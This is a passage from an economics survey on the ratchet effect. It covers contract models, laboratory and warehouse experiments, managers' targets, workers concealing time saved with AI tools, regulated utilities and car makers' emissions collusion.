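Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, reach a similar conclusion for much larger changes. They study a seller who offers one item in each of two periods to a consumer whose valuation of it only partly persists. A consumer who buys today shows that he values the item highly and can expect a higher price tomorrow, so he has reason to hold off. A seller who could commit would promise a lower price after a purchase than after a refusal. Without commitment, the seller would not keep that promise, and he earns no more than if he had announced both prices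 in advance, even if he learns something about the consumer. The proof covers only sellers who post prices, and it restricts what the seller may conclude from unexpected behaviour.

### Longer relationships and bad years

A factory or a utility usually operates for more than two periods, and with more time a principal might hope to learn about the agent gradually. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, examined a relationship that can last forever. A worker has either low or high costs, and only he knows which. Each period the firm offers him one or more contracts, and if he rejects them all, the relationship ends.

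The firm can learn a worker's costs gradually when both sides are fairly impatient. It offers two contracts, the low-cost worker chooses between them at random, and his choices reveal his costs within a limited number of periods. But when both sides are very patient, the firm can only either offer terms that both kinds of worker accept and never learn anything, or offer terms that a high-cost worker refuses and lose him at once.

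The firm's choice depends on how likely the worker is to have low costs. Suppose it earns 60 a month on terms that either type of worker would accept. If it instead sets the terms it would offer a worker it knew had low costs, it earns 100 a month if he does and nothing if he doesn't, because a high-cost worker would refuse. It therefore pools when the probability of low costs is below 60 percent and drives out the high-cost worker when the probability is higher. Both outcomes are wasteful, because pooling leads a low-cost worker to produce less than he should, and the harder terms drive away a high-cost worker who was worth employing.

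Patience prevents gradual learning because it makes hiding a low cost more valuable. A low-cost worker who passes for a high-cost one collects a rent in every later period, so the firm would have to offer a very large sum to make him reveal his cost. A high-cost worker would then accept the same sum and quit, a strategy that Gerardi and Maestri call "take the money and run". This is the same problem the regulator could not solve, and here it arises with only two kinds of agent.

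Their stark result depends on the assumption that the relationship ends when the worker refuses an offer. If the firm can rehire a worker who has refused, many outcomes become possible, and in some of them a patient firm does almost as well as if it could commit. So the model does not imply that every long relationship ends in permanent secrecy.

Acharya and Ortner (2017), in *Progressive Learning*, change another assumption by letting the value of the work rise and fall over time. Suppose an employer can hire a contractor in each of two seasons. The job is worth 100 in a good season and 60 in a bad one. The contractor's cost is either 40 or 80, and fewer than a third of contractors have the low cost. The second season matters one and a half times as much as the first.

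If the first season is good, the employer offers 80, either kind of contractor accepts, and the employer learns nothing. If it is bad, only a low-cost contractor is worth hiring, but accepting reveals that his costs are low. He then loses the chance to earn 80 in a good second season for work that costs him 40. If that season has an even chance of being good, he expects to lose 20, which counts as 30 because the second season matters more. An offer of 70 is enough for him to accept, since it covers his cost of 40 and this loss of 30, and a high-cost contractor refuses it. The employer pays 70 for work worth 60, but more than recovers the difference by paying 40 instead of 80 if the next season is good.

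If the next season has an 80 percent chance of being good, the same reasoning gives an offer of 88, which a high-cost contractor would take too, so the offer fails to separate low-cost from high-cost contractors. The employer can learn the contractor's costs only in bad times with poor prospects, when the contractor has little future rent to protect.

Acharya and Ortner find that, over many periods, the principal can learn in steps and may eventually do as well as if the agent had no secrets. Learning can also stop early, and how much the principal learns may depend on when the bad years occur. If conditions do not vary from year to year and agents give the future more than half of the total weight, the principal learns nothing. These results assume that the parties do not randomise and that they play the equilibrium most favourable to the principal at each stage.

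### When the agent has no secret at the start

In all these models, the agent starts out knowing something the principal does not. Bhaskar drops this assumption. In his model, neither the firm nor the worker knows how hard the job will be, perhaps because the firm has just installed new equipment. Both learn from the results, but only the worker knows how much effort went into them.

If the worker shirks and the results are poor, the firm concludes that the job is hard and offers better terms. The worker now has private information that he didn't have when he was hired. He knows that his shirking was partly to blame for the results, so he expects the job to be easier than the firm does and expects to earn a rent.

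Suppose each small cut in effort brings the worker a later rent worth 3 roubles. To prevent these cuts, the firm must pay him at least 3 roubles more than the effort costs him. But then a little extra effort also earns him about 3 roubles more than it costs, so he overworks. If his good results lead the firm to think the job is easy and offer poor terms, he quits. So in the first period the firm can get him to make no effort or the greatest possible effort, but nothing in between. Bhaskar calls the ratchet effect here "totally destructive of incentives".

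That is too strong for ordinary workplaces, and Bhaskar shows the assumptions behind it. The worker's later terms leave him exactly indifferent between staying and quitting, so he leaves if the firm makes even the slightest overestimate. Intermediate effort becomes possible again if the firm is unsure what other jobs he could get, or if pay cannot fall below a floor and always leaves him better off than he would be elsewhere. With a pay floor, he may even work harder than he would if he had no future to consider. A long-term contract that binds both sides also solves the problem.

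### When a good record brings better pay

An agent with no secret at the start may instead try to look able, as Holmström's worker does in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). His wage in each period equals the output employers expect from him, and no contract rewards his output directly, so his only reward for good results is higher pay later. Economists call this motive career concerns. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the paper and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

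Suppose that when a worker produces more than employers estimated, they raise their estimate by half the difference. An extra unit this year then adds the value of half a unit to his wage next year. Under Weitzman's rule with an adjustment rate of 0.5, an extra unit adds half a unit to the manager's target. The revision is the same size in both cases, but the worker gains from it and the manager loses. Employers expect the worker to try hard and allow for it, so his effort doesn't fool them. He keeps trying because they would think him less able if he relaxed.

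The difference is whether good results improve the agent's alternatives. Good results from Bhaskar's worker show only that this particular job is easy, which doesn't matter to other employers. Laffont and Tirole likewise assume that what the firm could earn elsewhere does not depend on its first-period cost. The agent's initial knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because Bhaskar's worker starts out knowing as little as Holmström's and still has reason to hold back.

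Many agents fall between these cases. A pieceworker who shows she is unusually fast may face a rate cut, but a rival factory may also offer her a better job. If her speed comes from a trick that works only on her employer's machines, the rival has little reason to make that offer, so she would do better to keep the trick to herself.

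## Evidence from workers, managers and laboratory experiments

The ratchet principle is that targets rise after good performance, and the ratchet effect is that people hold back because of it. The principle is easy to check, since a firm's records contain both last year's results and this year's targets. Evidence for it is often taken as evidence for the effect, but targets can rise after good performance without causing people to hold back.

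Suppose a regional sales manager has a target of 100 and sells 110, and the firm raises her target to 106. If her market is growing and the same effort would now sell 118, she would beat the new target by 12 units instead of 10. Her job has become easier even though her target has gone up, so she has no reason to regret selling 110. Conversely, a factory's target hardly ever rises if its manager holds back and stops at 101 every year.

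To find a ratchet effect, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done if good performance had not affected their later terms. Ordinary records rarely contain that comparison, but experiments can create it because the experimenter decides how performance affects later targets.

### Three laboratory experiments

In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and Chinese managers play a game between firms and planners. A firm knows whether it is productive and chooses its output. The planner sees only the output and then sets an easy or a tough target. Theory predicts pooling, in which productive firms choose the same low output as unproductive ones to avoid a tough target. The managers had faced this situation in their own work, so one might have expected them to see the reason for holding back output immediately.

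Among both students and managers, play moved towards pooling only gradually and never got all the way there. Many players with a productive firm began by producing a lot, and had to learn from the tough targets that followed. When Cooper and colleagues multiplied the payments by five, players were significantly more strategic at the start. They also found that describing the game in terms of planners and managers, instead of neutral labels, made the real managers more strategic but had little effect on the students. The managers' experience apparently helped them less when the same incentives came in an unfamiliar form.

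Charness and colleagues tested whether the ratchet effect persists under competition, when people can deal with someone else. In both their theoretical model and their experiment, the worker's ability is hidden and the worker and firm interact over several periods. They observed substantial ratchet effects without competition, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the workers or the firms.

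Competition between firms weakens the ratchet effect because a fast worker can leave for a rival. Competition between workers also weakens it, though less obviously, because an able worker can no longer expect higher pay later from hiding her ability now. Suppose a job is worth the effort to an able worker if it pays more than 40, and to a less able one if it pays more than 80. If only one able worker wants the job and the firm doesn't know she is able, she can hope to be paid 80. If a second able worker wants the same job, either of them would take it for a little over 40 rather than lose it, so an able worker who had hidden her ability earlier would have given up money for nothing.

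So workers don't hold back when hiding their speed would earn them no later rent, even if they aren't well paid. This result holds only if a worker's speed is valuable to other employers or if other workers can replace her. Neither condition held for many Soviet factories, which dealt with one planning office and could not switch to another.

In these games, a player holds back by choosing a lower number, not by actually working slowly. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, gave people real work at a piece rate. They compared judging productivity by each worker's own output with judging it by a group's output. They found strong evidence that workers restricted their output when they were judged individually.

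Judging the group weakened the effect, and Weitzman's formula may explain why. With an interest rate of 10 percent and an adjustment rate of 0.5, a worker whose own output sets her next target keeps 17 percent of the value of an extra unit. If the target follows the average of ten workers, her extra unit raises it by only a tenth as much. Her loss falls from 83 percent of the unit's value to about 8 percent, and she keeps about 92 percent.

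That protection depends on each worker deciding alone. If all ten agree to slow down by the same amount, the average falls by that amount, and the group faces the same trade-off that a single worker faced before. Cardella and Depew found that the ratchet effect came back when workers could communicate, as this reasoning implies. Their result also fits what Mathewson and Roy described on shop floors.

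Because the task was real, Cardella and Depew could also examine whether holding back limits learning. People get better at most jobs by doing them, so a worker who holds back gets less practice and may end up slower than she would have been, even after the reason for holding back has gone. In the standard models, holding back doesn't affect her ability, but if ability grows with use, some of the loss is permanent.

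### A trial in a warehouse

The best evidence from a real workplace suggests the opposite. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, worked with a firm that fills online orders. Its workers collect products from storage and scan each one, so the firm has a minute-by-minute record of their speed. Because some products are harder to handle than others, the firm divided the warehouse into 75 areas and set a target rate for each. Workers earned a bonus that depended on their speed relative to these targets. The average bonus was about 10 percent of a week's salary, and the maximum was about 38 percent.

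When the firm introduced the bonus with fixed target rates, the workers' output rose by about 12.5 percent, judging by a comparison with a second warehouse where pay did not change. So if adding a ratchet later made no difference, it could not be because the workers were indifferent to the bonus.

The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 1,294 newly hired workers, who joined in 40 weekly cohorts. Everyone had fixed targets for the first three weeks. In week 3, workers in the treatment group learned that their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 would determine half of their target for weeks 7 to 9, and the average speed of experienced workers would determine the other half. Workers in the control group knew that their speed in weeks 4 to 6 would not affect their targets for weeks 7 to 9. Both groups had the same targets in weeks 4 to 6, so any difference in speed during those weeks should come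 from the treatment group's concern about its later targets.

Suppose the target is 100 scans an hour and a treated worker can do 110. If she works at 110, she is 10 percent above the target for three weeks, but her next target rises to 105. At the same speed, she is then less than 5 percent above it, so she loses about half of what she gained, while a control worker loses nothing.

The treatment group worked only 0.1 percent slower than the control group, which could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.2 percent to an increase of 1.0 percent. Abeler and colleagues had estimated that a fully rational worker would slow down by at least 5.5 percent, after allowing for impatience, pride in the work and fear of dismissal. Even in week 6, the reduction was only 0.5 percent among workers who stayed past week 9 and so had to work under the new target.

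Three weeks may be too short for people to work out what is going on. A second trial with 1,447 workers lasted ten months and based targets on the average speed of several workers, who could also learn from one another. Output fell by 1.0 percent. The response grew slightly over that time, but not significantly.

Abeler and colleagues think that most workers did not see the incentive. They tested this by inviting the same warehouse workers to do an online task under one of two schemes. The complex scheme copied the one in the warehouse. The simple scheme also punished early effort, but it stated the cost in money, made the calculation easier and removed distracting variation in the targets. Workers barely responded to the complex scheme, but under the simple one they reduced their effort by almost the predicted amount. When asked what the best strategy would be, 19 percent of workers under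 the complex scheme and 44 percent under the simple one mentioned the effect on later pay.

This experiment rules out some other explanations of the warehouse result. Nobody could be dismissed for working slowly in the online task, so fear of dismissal can't explain why people kept working hard in it. Workers who noticed the incentive online had also slowed down more in the warehouse. Those who scored low on a short test of looking past a puzzle's obvious answer responded less under both schemes. A separate group of online workers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, behaved similarly.

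The researchers acknowledge that they did not register their analysis in advance. The main trial also used new employees whose altered targets lasted only three weeks, and a worker who expects to stay for ten years has more reason to hold back. Still, two large randomized trials found almost no holding back under a scheme that economists would expect to cause it, and the version published in 2025 keeps the conclusion that workers supplied more effort than a fully rational person would.

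The laboratory and warehouse results are compatible if people hold back only once they understand that performing well now will bring them worse terms later. The Chinese players learned this from one tough target after another, and Mathewson's tyre workers learned it from a rate cut. The warehouse workers could learn it only from a formula that averaged their speed with other people's, was applied separately to dozens of areas and took effect weeks later. A principal that revises targets quietly may therefore see a weaker ratchet effect than one that revises them openly, at least until someone explains the formula to the workers.

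### Teachers and store managers

Outside experiments, researchers have to find people who face the same targets but have different reasons to care about the next ones. Hugh Macartney's *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (2016) does this with schools in North Carolina. The state rewarded schools whose pupils scored better than their earlier scores predicted, so a high score in fifth grade raised the sixth-grade target. A school that continued to eighth grade had to meet that target itself, while a school that ended with fifth grade left it to another school.

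If schools respond to the ratchet, those that keep their pupils after fifth grade should do less to raise fifth-grade scores than those whose pupils move to another school. Macartney found this pattern and concluded that the scheme caused a ratchet effect. The same logic applies to the Soviet manager who is about to retire. The difference between the two kinds of school shows that effort depended on who would face the later target, but it doesn't measure how far below their best the schools were working overall, because even a school that loses its pupils after fifth grade has to think about the targets for its earlier grades.

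Managers reveal that they are withholding performance near the end of the year, when they know roughly what the year's total will be and can still influence it. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, summarises a study of retail store managers by Bouwens and Kroos (2011). Managers with good sales in the first three quarters slackened in the fourth, then easily met the next year's sales target.

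A final quarter could also be slow because the manager's bonus is already safe and the manager relaxes, or because an ordinary quarter follows three lucky ones. But if luck were the only cause, the good quarters would have raised the next target and the manager would have struggled to reach it. These managers reached it easily, which suggests they had held something back. They may still have relaxed because their bonuses were safe, and got an easy target as a side effect. Separating this motive from a wish to keep the next target low would require similar managers whose next target did not depend on this year's sales. *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2018) describes a study of 354 units of a European employment agency that examined whether comparing managers with their peers changes this behaviour.

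Managers can also hold back profit without selling any less. Accounting rules leave room for judgement about when to record some income and costs, so a manager can move profit from one year to another. Hwang, Leone and Rock (2002) found that budgets respond asymmetrically to surprises because unexpected gains in earnings tend to last. This discouraged managers from using accounting judgements to raise their reported income. As with the Soviet factories that left output out of their reports, the missing performance may exist but not appear in the figures.

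How much a superior adjusts a target after seeing results depends on how much she already knows. In Hwang's own model, the superior combines what she expected with what she observes and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose headquarters expects a new store to sell 100, with a typical error of 10, and sales also vary by about 10 from year to year through luck. Headquarters should then move the target by half of any surprise, so sales of 110 lead to a target of 105. If it knows similar stores well and its typical error is only 5, it should move the target by a fifth of the surprise, to 102. Hwang concludes that the ratchet effect is strongest when the superior knows least, and that noisy measures weaken it because the superior learns less from them.

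Trust between superiors and employees matters as well. Bol's *How do targets shape trust and motivation* reports that superiors built about 27 percent of past performance into new targets when trust was high and 60 percent when it was low. If these figures are treated as adjustment rates in Weitzman's model, with an interest rate of 10 percent, an employee would keep 27 percent of the value of extra output when trust is high and 14 percent when it is low. Employees may also react differently to the same practice. Brück, Knauer and colleagues surveyed bank employees for *Determinants of the ratchet effect* and linked the effect to how strongly employees dislike risk.

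### Targets that rise but feel easier

A study of senior managers, however, rejected the ratchet effect. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019. Like earlier researchers, they found strong evidence for the ratchet principle, meaning that firms raised targets after good performance. But managers who had performed well one year tended to find their target less difficult the next.

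A manager has no reason to fear a higher target unless it will also be harder to reach. If good results leave her with an easier target, as with the sales manager at the start of this section, holding back would only hurt her. Matějka and colleagues therefore measured how past performance affects changes in perceived target difficulty. A ratchet effect should produce a positive relationship, with targets feeling harder after good years, but they found a negative one.

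They also used a mathematical model to show that the tests in earlier research can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. For example, a researcher who treats every slow final quarter after a good start as proof of holding back would wrongly count a manager who worked hard early in the year so that she could relax at Christmas, even if her firm had promised never to change her target. Asking managers how difficult the next target feels avoids inferring their motives from the timing of sales.

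One explanation for why firms leave their best managers with easier targets is that they want those managers to keep performing and to stay. If a firm took back every gain, its executives would soon stop producing gains or leave. It may therefore raise targets by less than it could, and let a manager who has revealed a good year keep part of the benefit. In the surveys, the pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits this explanation. It was also stronger where managers who performed well had more private information about future performance.

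Two other studies had similar results. Hwang reports that Indjejikian and Nanda (2002) found that managers who earned an above-target bonus tended to earn one again, because firms usually updated targets only partially. A survey of 666 entities, described on an LSE blog, found that managers with good results got comparatively easy targets.

Withheld performance could also explain the finding of Matějka and colleagues, because the performance they measure is what managers chose to deliver. Suppose a manager could beat her target by 20 percent but stops at 5 percent. The survey records a good year, the firm raises her target slightly, and she finds the new target easy because she has so much in reserve. Bouwens and Kroos interpret easy targets among their store managers this way. A manager who trusts her firm could therefore give the same survey answer as one who holds back to keep her targets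 low.

Differences between firms help to choose between these readings. If easy targets came mainly from managers holding back, they should be less common where firms can credibly promise not to exploit good results, because managers there have less reason to hold back. Matějka and colleagues found that easy targets were more common in such firms. The link between easy targets and private information is less helpful, because a manager who knows more than her superiors also has more to hide.

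The evidence has limits under either reading. The surveys record how difficult managers say their targets are, but they don't measure effort or what the managers could have achieved. The result describes a tendency across firms, so some managers could still face harder targets after good years and respond by holding back. It also concerns senior people, whom firms want to keep and who can often find work elsewhere, which gives them more bargaining power than a pieceworker whose rate the firm cuts. Even among managers, a supervisor's rank is an important influence on whether a commitment to play down past performance is credible, as Bouwens, Hofmann and Schwaiger (2023) found in *Target setting in hierarchies*.

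Taken at face value, the study implies that rising targets, which are very common, are not enough to establish a ratchet effect. Agents must also expect to lose more from the higher target than they gained from the good performance, and in a long relationship the principal may have good reasons to prevent that.

### Employees who hide what AI tools save them

Office workers now face a version of the pieceworker's problem. Suppose an employee uses an AI tool to write a report in four hours that used to take eight. If she hands it in at noon, her manager may expect two reports a day from then on. She can keep the afternoon free by waiting until the end of the day, at least until her colleagues reveal that she finishes early.

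Hidden use of AI at work seems to be common. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 percent of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. But employees can hide their use of AI without hiding the time it saves. An employee who delivered twice as many reports and pretended to have written them all herself would raise her manager's expectations as surely as if she had admitted using AI.

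The reasons people give for hiding their use of AI also tend to differ from the ratchet effect. In a 2024 survey by the software company Slack, 48 percent of desk workers said they would be uncomfortable telling their manager that they had used AI for common tasks. The main reasons were that it felt like cheating and that they might seem less competent or lazy. Someone with these worries would keep quiet even if her employer promised never to increase her workload. Microsoft and LinkedIn reported the same year that 53 percent of people who used AI at work worried that using it on important tasks made them look replaceable. This worry is closer to the ratchet effect, since it is about being penalized for showing what one can do with a tool, but the feared penalty is losing the job rather than getting a higher target.

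These surveys measured embarrassment and fear of replacement. Fear of higher targets is so far only a plausible guess at why workers might under-report the time AI saves them. The warehouse trial suggests a way to test it. An employer could promise a randomly chosen half of its staff that their workload would stay the same for a year, however much they did with AI, and see whether that half reported saving more time.

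## Firms that hold back to avoid stricter regulation

A regulated company can face the same problem as the employee who finishes her report at noon. If it shows that it can run a power network for less money, or build a car that pollutes less, the regulator may demand that performance from then on. Laffont and Tirole's model describes such a regulator. Evidence that real companies hold back for this reason is harder to find, because a company that pollutes more than it needs to may simply be saving money.

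### Cost savings before a price review

An electricity distributor usually has no local competitor, so a regulator limits what it can charge. Under a price cap, the regulator fixes prices for several years and the company keeps whatever it saves in that time. The regulator then reviews the company's costs and sets new prices to cover them, so the savings go to customers from that point.

The value of a saving therefore depends on when the company makes it. Suppose reviews take place every four years and a new billing system would save $1 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a company that installs the system just after a review keeps four years of savings, worth $3.17 million. If it installs the system a year before the next review, it keeps only one year of savings, worth $0.91 million. If the system costs $500,000, installing it a year before the review would still be profitable,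 but the company does better to wait until just after the review and keep all four years of savings.

The company may also let its costs rise before a review. If the regulator looks only at the final year, an unnecessary $1 million of spending in that year costs the company $0.91 million in today's money. It then brings in an extra $1 million a year for four years, worth $2.88 million today, if the company stops the spending after the review.

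Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, found a similar pattern among electricity distributors in Chile, where reviews take place every four years. The companies' reported costs fell relative to their revenue after price caps began. But from 1989 on, these costs fell sharply after each review and then rose again at the time of the next one.

Di Tella and Dyck call strategic behaviour a possible explanation, and the cost figures alone don't support a stronger claim. A drop in revenue would raise the ratio even if costs stayed the same, and a company might have honest reasons to leave some maintenance until late in the period. Still, bad luck is unlikely to recur every four years. Chilean law also gives companies some protection, because it bases prices on the estimated costs of an efficient "model company" instead of each distributor's own accounts.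 But the consultants who estimate those costs have to rely on information from real companies, so a distributor could still hope that reporting high costs would influence the estimates.

Costs did fall over the whole period. If the companies were behaving strategically, the reviews delayed some savings and partly reversed others, but did not stop the companies from becoming more efficient.

### Hospital targets in England

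Public services can face the same problem when a ministry sets their targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) examines the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government rated hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars on how well they met their targets. Chief executives could lose their jobs over a poor rating. Bevan and Hood list the ratchet effect among the kinds of gaming that such a system encourages.

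They mostly document other kinds of gaming. For example, ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. Those services made their performance look better than it was, whereas managers who fear a ratchet want their performance to look worse, or at least no better than necessary.

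The way the government set its targets may explain the difference. Missing a target brought an immediate penalty, and in some areas the government had announced the next targets years ahead. Its 2000 plan, for instance, would cut the longest wait for a hospital operation from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. Doing unusually well in 2002 would not have changed that timetable, so a hospital had little to gain by holding back. The English case is therefore better evidence that managers respond to current targets than that they respond to the fear of harder targets later.

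### The German car makers' agreement

Pollution regulators want to know what technology can do as well as what it costs. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken European Union competition law by coordinating how they cleaned diesel exhaust. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had the technology to go beyond the legal limits, but "avoided to compete on using this technology's full potential", as quoted in EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021).

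The technology sprays AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust, where it turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the driver has to refill the tank sooner or the car needs a bigger tank, which adds weight and takes up space in the boot.

According to the European Commission's official summary of the decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021, Polish edition), the companies agreed at a meeting on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, so most manufacturers would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres. In 2011 they confirmed that they wanted to move to smaller tanks in the medium term. They also exchanged details of their models' tank sizes, ranges and assumed consumption.

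The companies knew that using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust more than the law required in some real driving conditions, and they expected AdBlue consumption to rise when stricter rules came in. They signalled to one another that they would not aim to do better than the standards then in force.

They never carried out the agreement on tank sizes. Their tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed, and at a meeting on 1 October 2014 they confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform size. Daimler reported the contacts to the Commission in December 2015, and Volkswagen applied for leniency in July 2016. The Commission inspected the companies' premises in 2017, and all of them eventually settled.

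Daimler paid nothing because it had come forward first. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million, after a 45 percent reduction for cooperating, and BMW about €373 million. It also took 20 percent off every fine because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and a further 10 percent because the companies settled.

BMW disputes that the talks had any effect. According to Rebstock, in the BMW press release *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, the talks were meant to get the oil industry to build a convenient refilling network, and BMW fitted most of its diesel cars with two tanks that together held far more than the agreed amount. BMW had an obvious interest in saying so, but tanks also stayed larger according to the Commission's summary. BMW also points out that the Commission dropped its most serious charges, which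 concerned software to restrict AdBlue dosing and a delay in fitting particle filters to petrol cars. *The car emission cleaning cartel*, a note on the case by the law firm Ashurst, attributes the end of the particle-filter charge to insufficient evidence.

### Whether the German companies feared stricter limits

The Commission proved that the companies had coordinated, but it didn't have to prove why. Its summary mentions that small tanks save weight and space, but doesn't mention any wish to prevent stricter limits.

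The companies could have agreed on small tanks just to save money, even if they expected the law never to change. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimate that each extra litre of tank cost about €42 to build. Diesel cars with the technology had tanks of about 16 litres on average and would have needed roughly 13 more to meet the legal limit on the road, at a cost of about €550 per car. The larger tank would also have taken up boot space that buyers valued at around €230.

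The same study also casts doubt on whether the companies were cleaning exactly as much as the law required. In road tests by an independent company, these diesel cars emitted three times the legal limit on average, and nearly three quarters of the models exceeded it. They could still be sold because the official test took place in a laboratory. Alé-Chilet and colleagues therefore treat the companies as having broken a rule together. A company that breaks a rule alone stands out and gives honest competitors a reason to report it. If several do it together, none of them looks unusual, they share the damage to their reputations, and a government may hesitate to punish so much of an important industry. The study estimates that acting together lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what they would have done separately.

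The timing also weakens the case for a ratchet effect. The European Union announced its next limit for nitrogen oxides in 2007, two years before the meeting on tank sizes, so the companies could not have been trying to keep that limit from becoming law. They might have worried about the limit after it, but Alé-Chilet and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that regulators base new standards on past compliance, so their estimates don't show how much this mattered.

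The companies did pay attention to future rules. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter its competition department sent on the day of the decision, lists other contacts the department had looked into, including talks about a common position on future emissions laws. The department decided not to pursue these because companies may jointly try to influence legislation as long as they don't use this to coordinate their conduct in the market. Such lobbying would have been harder if one of the three had been selling cars that already met a stricter limit. Fear of stricter limits is therefore a plausible additional motive for the agreement, but no one has shown that the companies acted on it.

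### The 1969 case against American car makers

An older American case comes closer to a ratchet effect, because the law tied what companies would have to do to what they showed they could do. In January 1969 the United States Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to slow the development and installation of pollution-control devices. Under a 1955 agreement, they shared their patents on such devices without charging royalties. The department alleged that they had also agreed that none would install a device before the others.

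One allegation concerned a simple device that returns leaking gases to the engine. According to the department, the companies could have fitted it to 1962 models nationwide, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California.

Another concerned exhaust controls in California. Under a 1960 state law, exhaust controls would become compulsory on new cars soon after a state board approved at least two devices. A car maker with a working device could therefore bring the requirement into force by submitting it. The Justice Department alleged that in early 1964 the companies agreed to tell the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. That June the board approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then met the 1966 date with their own systems.

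The case ended without a trial in October 1969, when the court approved a settlement. The companies admitted nothing, but promised to license their existing patents free of charge and not to obstruct the development of such devices. The settlement also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. American officials evidently considered such statements more dangerous than the Commission did in 2021.

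If the allegation about exhaust controls is true, the companies' conduct fits the definition of a ratchet effect well. They wanted to avoid the cost of the controls, which they would have to pay only if the state made controls compulsory, and that depended on what someone showed to be possible. If the law had simply set 1966 as the date, they would have gained much less by claiming that the task was impossible. They met the earlier date, which suggests that they had understated their capacity, although they may also have worked faster once they had no choice. The delay of the other device is weaker evidence. The device cost money and drivers would hardly have noticed it, so a company might have put it off regardless of what it expected from the law.

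### Why hiding took an agreement

In both car cases, the companies are alleged to have acted together. A Soviet manager could keep his target down alone, because the planners based it on his own factory's output. But a pollution standard usually applies to a whole industry, so a company that hides a cleaner engine achieves little if a competitor sells one. Every company that has the technology must hold it back, including those outside the industry. In California, the four outside suppliers were enough to bring the requirement into force.

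Each member of such an agreement may also be tempted to break it. A car maker with a bigger AdBlue tank could advertise cleaner exhaust or lower its own risk of punishment. The German press has reported that the companies worried in internal papers about an "arms race" over tank sizes, which suggests that they didn't expect one another to hold back without an agreement. Charness and colleagues found something similar in the laboratory, where competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect.

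But an agreement to hold back doesn't prove that companies fear a stricter standard. They may collude because each would otherwise have to spend money to keep up with the others, or, as Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue, because breaking the law together is safer than breaking it alone. The known cases also don't show how common this conduct is, because secret agreements that nobody reports never reach a court.

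### When revealing a cleaner technology pays

A company may even want a stricter standard, if meeting it would cost its competitors more. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) compares this incentive with the ratchet effect. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard for every firm in an industry. The firms then do research to make the standard cheaper to meet, and the regulator revises it after seeing the results. Finally, the firms compete for customers, with costs that depend on the revised standard.

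Nobody in this model has private information. The regulator sees what each firm has achieved, so a firm can keep the standard down only by doing less research. The problem arises entirely because the regulator can't commit to the standard it first announced.

Puller shows that a monopolist always has reason to hold back in this situation. With several firms, however, a stricter standard also raises the costs of the others, which helps a firm that can meet it cheaply. A simple example shows how the two forces compare. Suppose two firms make refrigerators at a cost of €400 each, and the market price in euros is 1,000 minus the number of refrigerators sold, in thousands. If each firm chooses how many to make while taking the other's output as given, its profit in thousands of euros is

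profit = (1,000 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)²/9.

Each firm therefore earns €40 million. Suppose one of them could develop a more efficient refrigerator that costs €20 more to make, and that the regulator would then require every new refrigerator to be as efficient. If the rival could copy the design, its cost per refrigerator would also rise by €20. If patents prevented this and the rival had to find another way to meet the standard, its cost per refrigerator might rise by €100.

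| Situation | Firm's profit if it holds back | Firm's profit if it reveals the design |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | €90.0 million | €84.1 million |
| Rival can copy the design | €40.0 million | €37.4 million |
| Rival cannot copy the design | €40.0 million | €48.4 million |

By the formula, revealing the design is profitable with two firms if the rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as the firm's own, here by more than €40. With five similar firms, the same kind of calculation shows that the rivals' costs need to rise by only 1.25 times as much as the firm's own. The gain also has to cover the cost of the research.

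So holding back is better for a monopolist, for firms that act as one, and for a firm whose rivals can quickly copy what it does. Revealing what it can do is better for a firm that has a large cost advantage and can keep it. The 1955 patent agreement made holding back more attractive to the American car makers, because none of them could expect to burden the others with a device they were all free to use.

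Puller gives examples of firms that seem to have wanted stricter rules. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency standards. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for ozone-depleting gases, planned to stop making those gases ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt competitors without substitutes. In the 1980s Chrysler favoured a stricter fuel-economy standard than General Motors and Ford did, because it had already stopped making many of its large cars.

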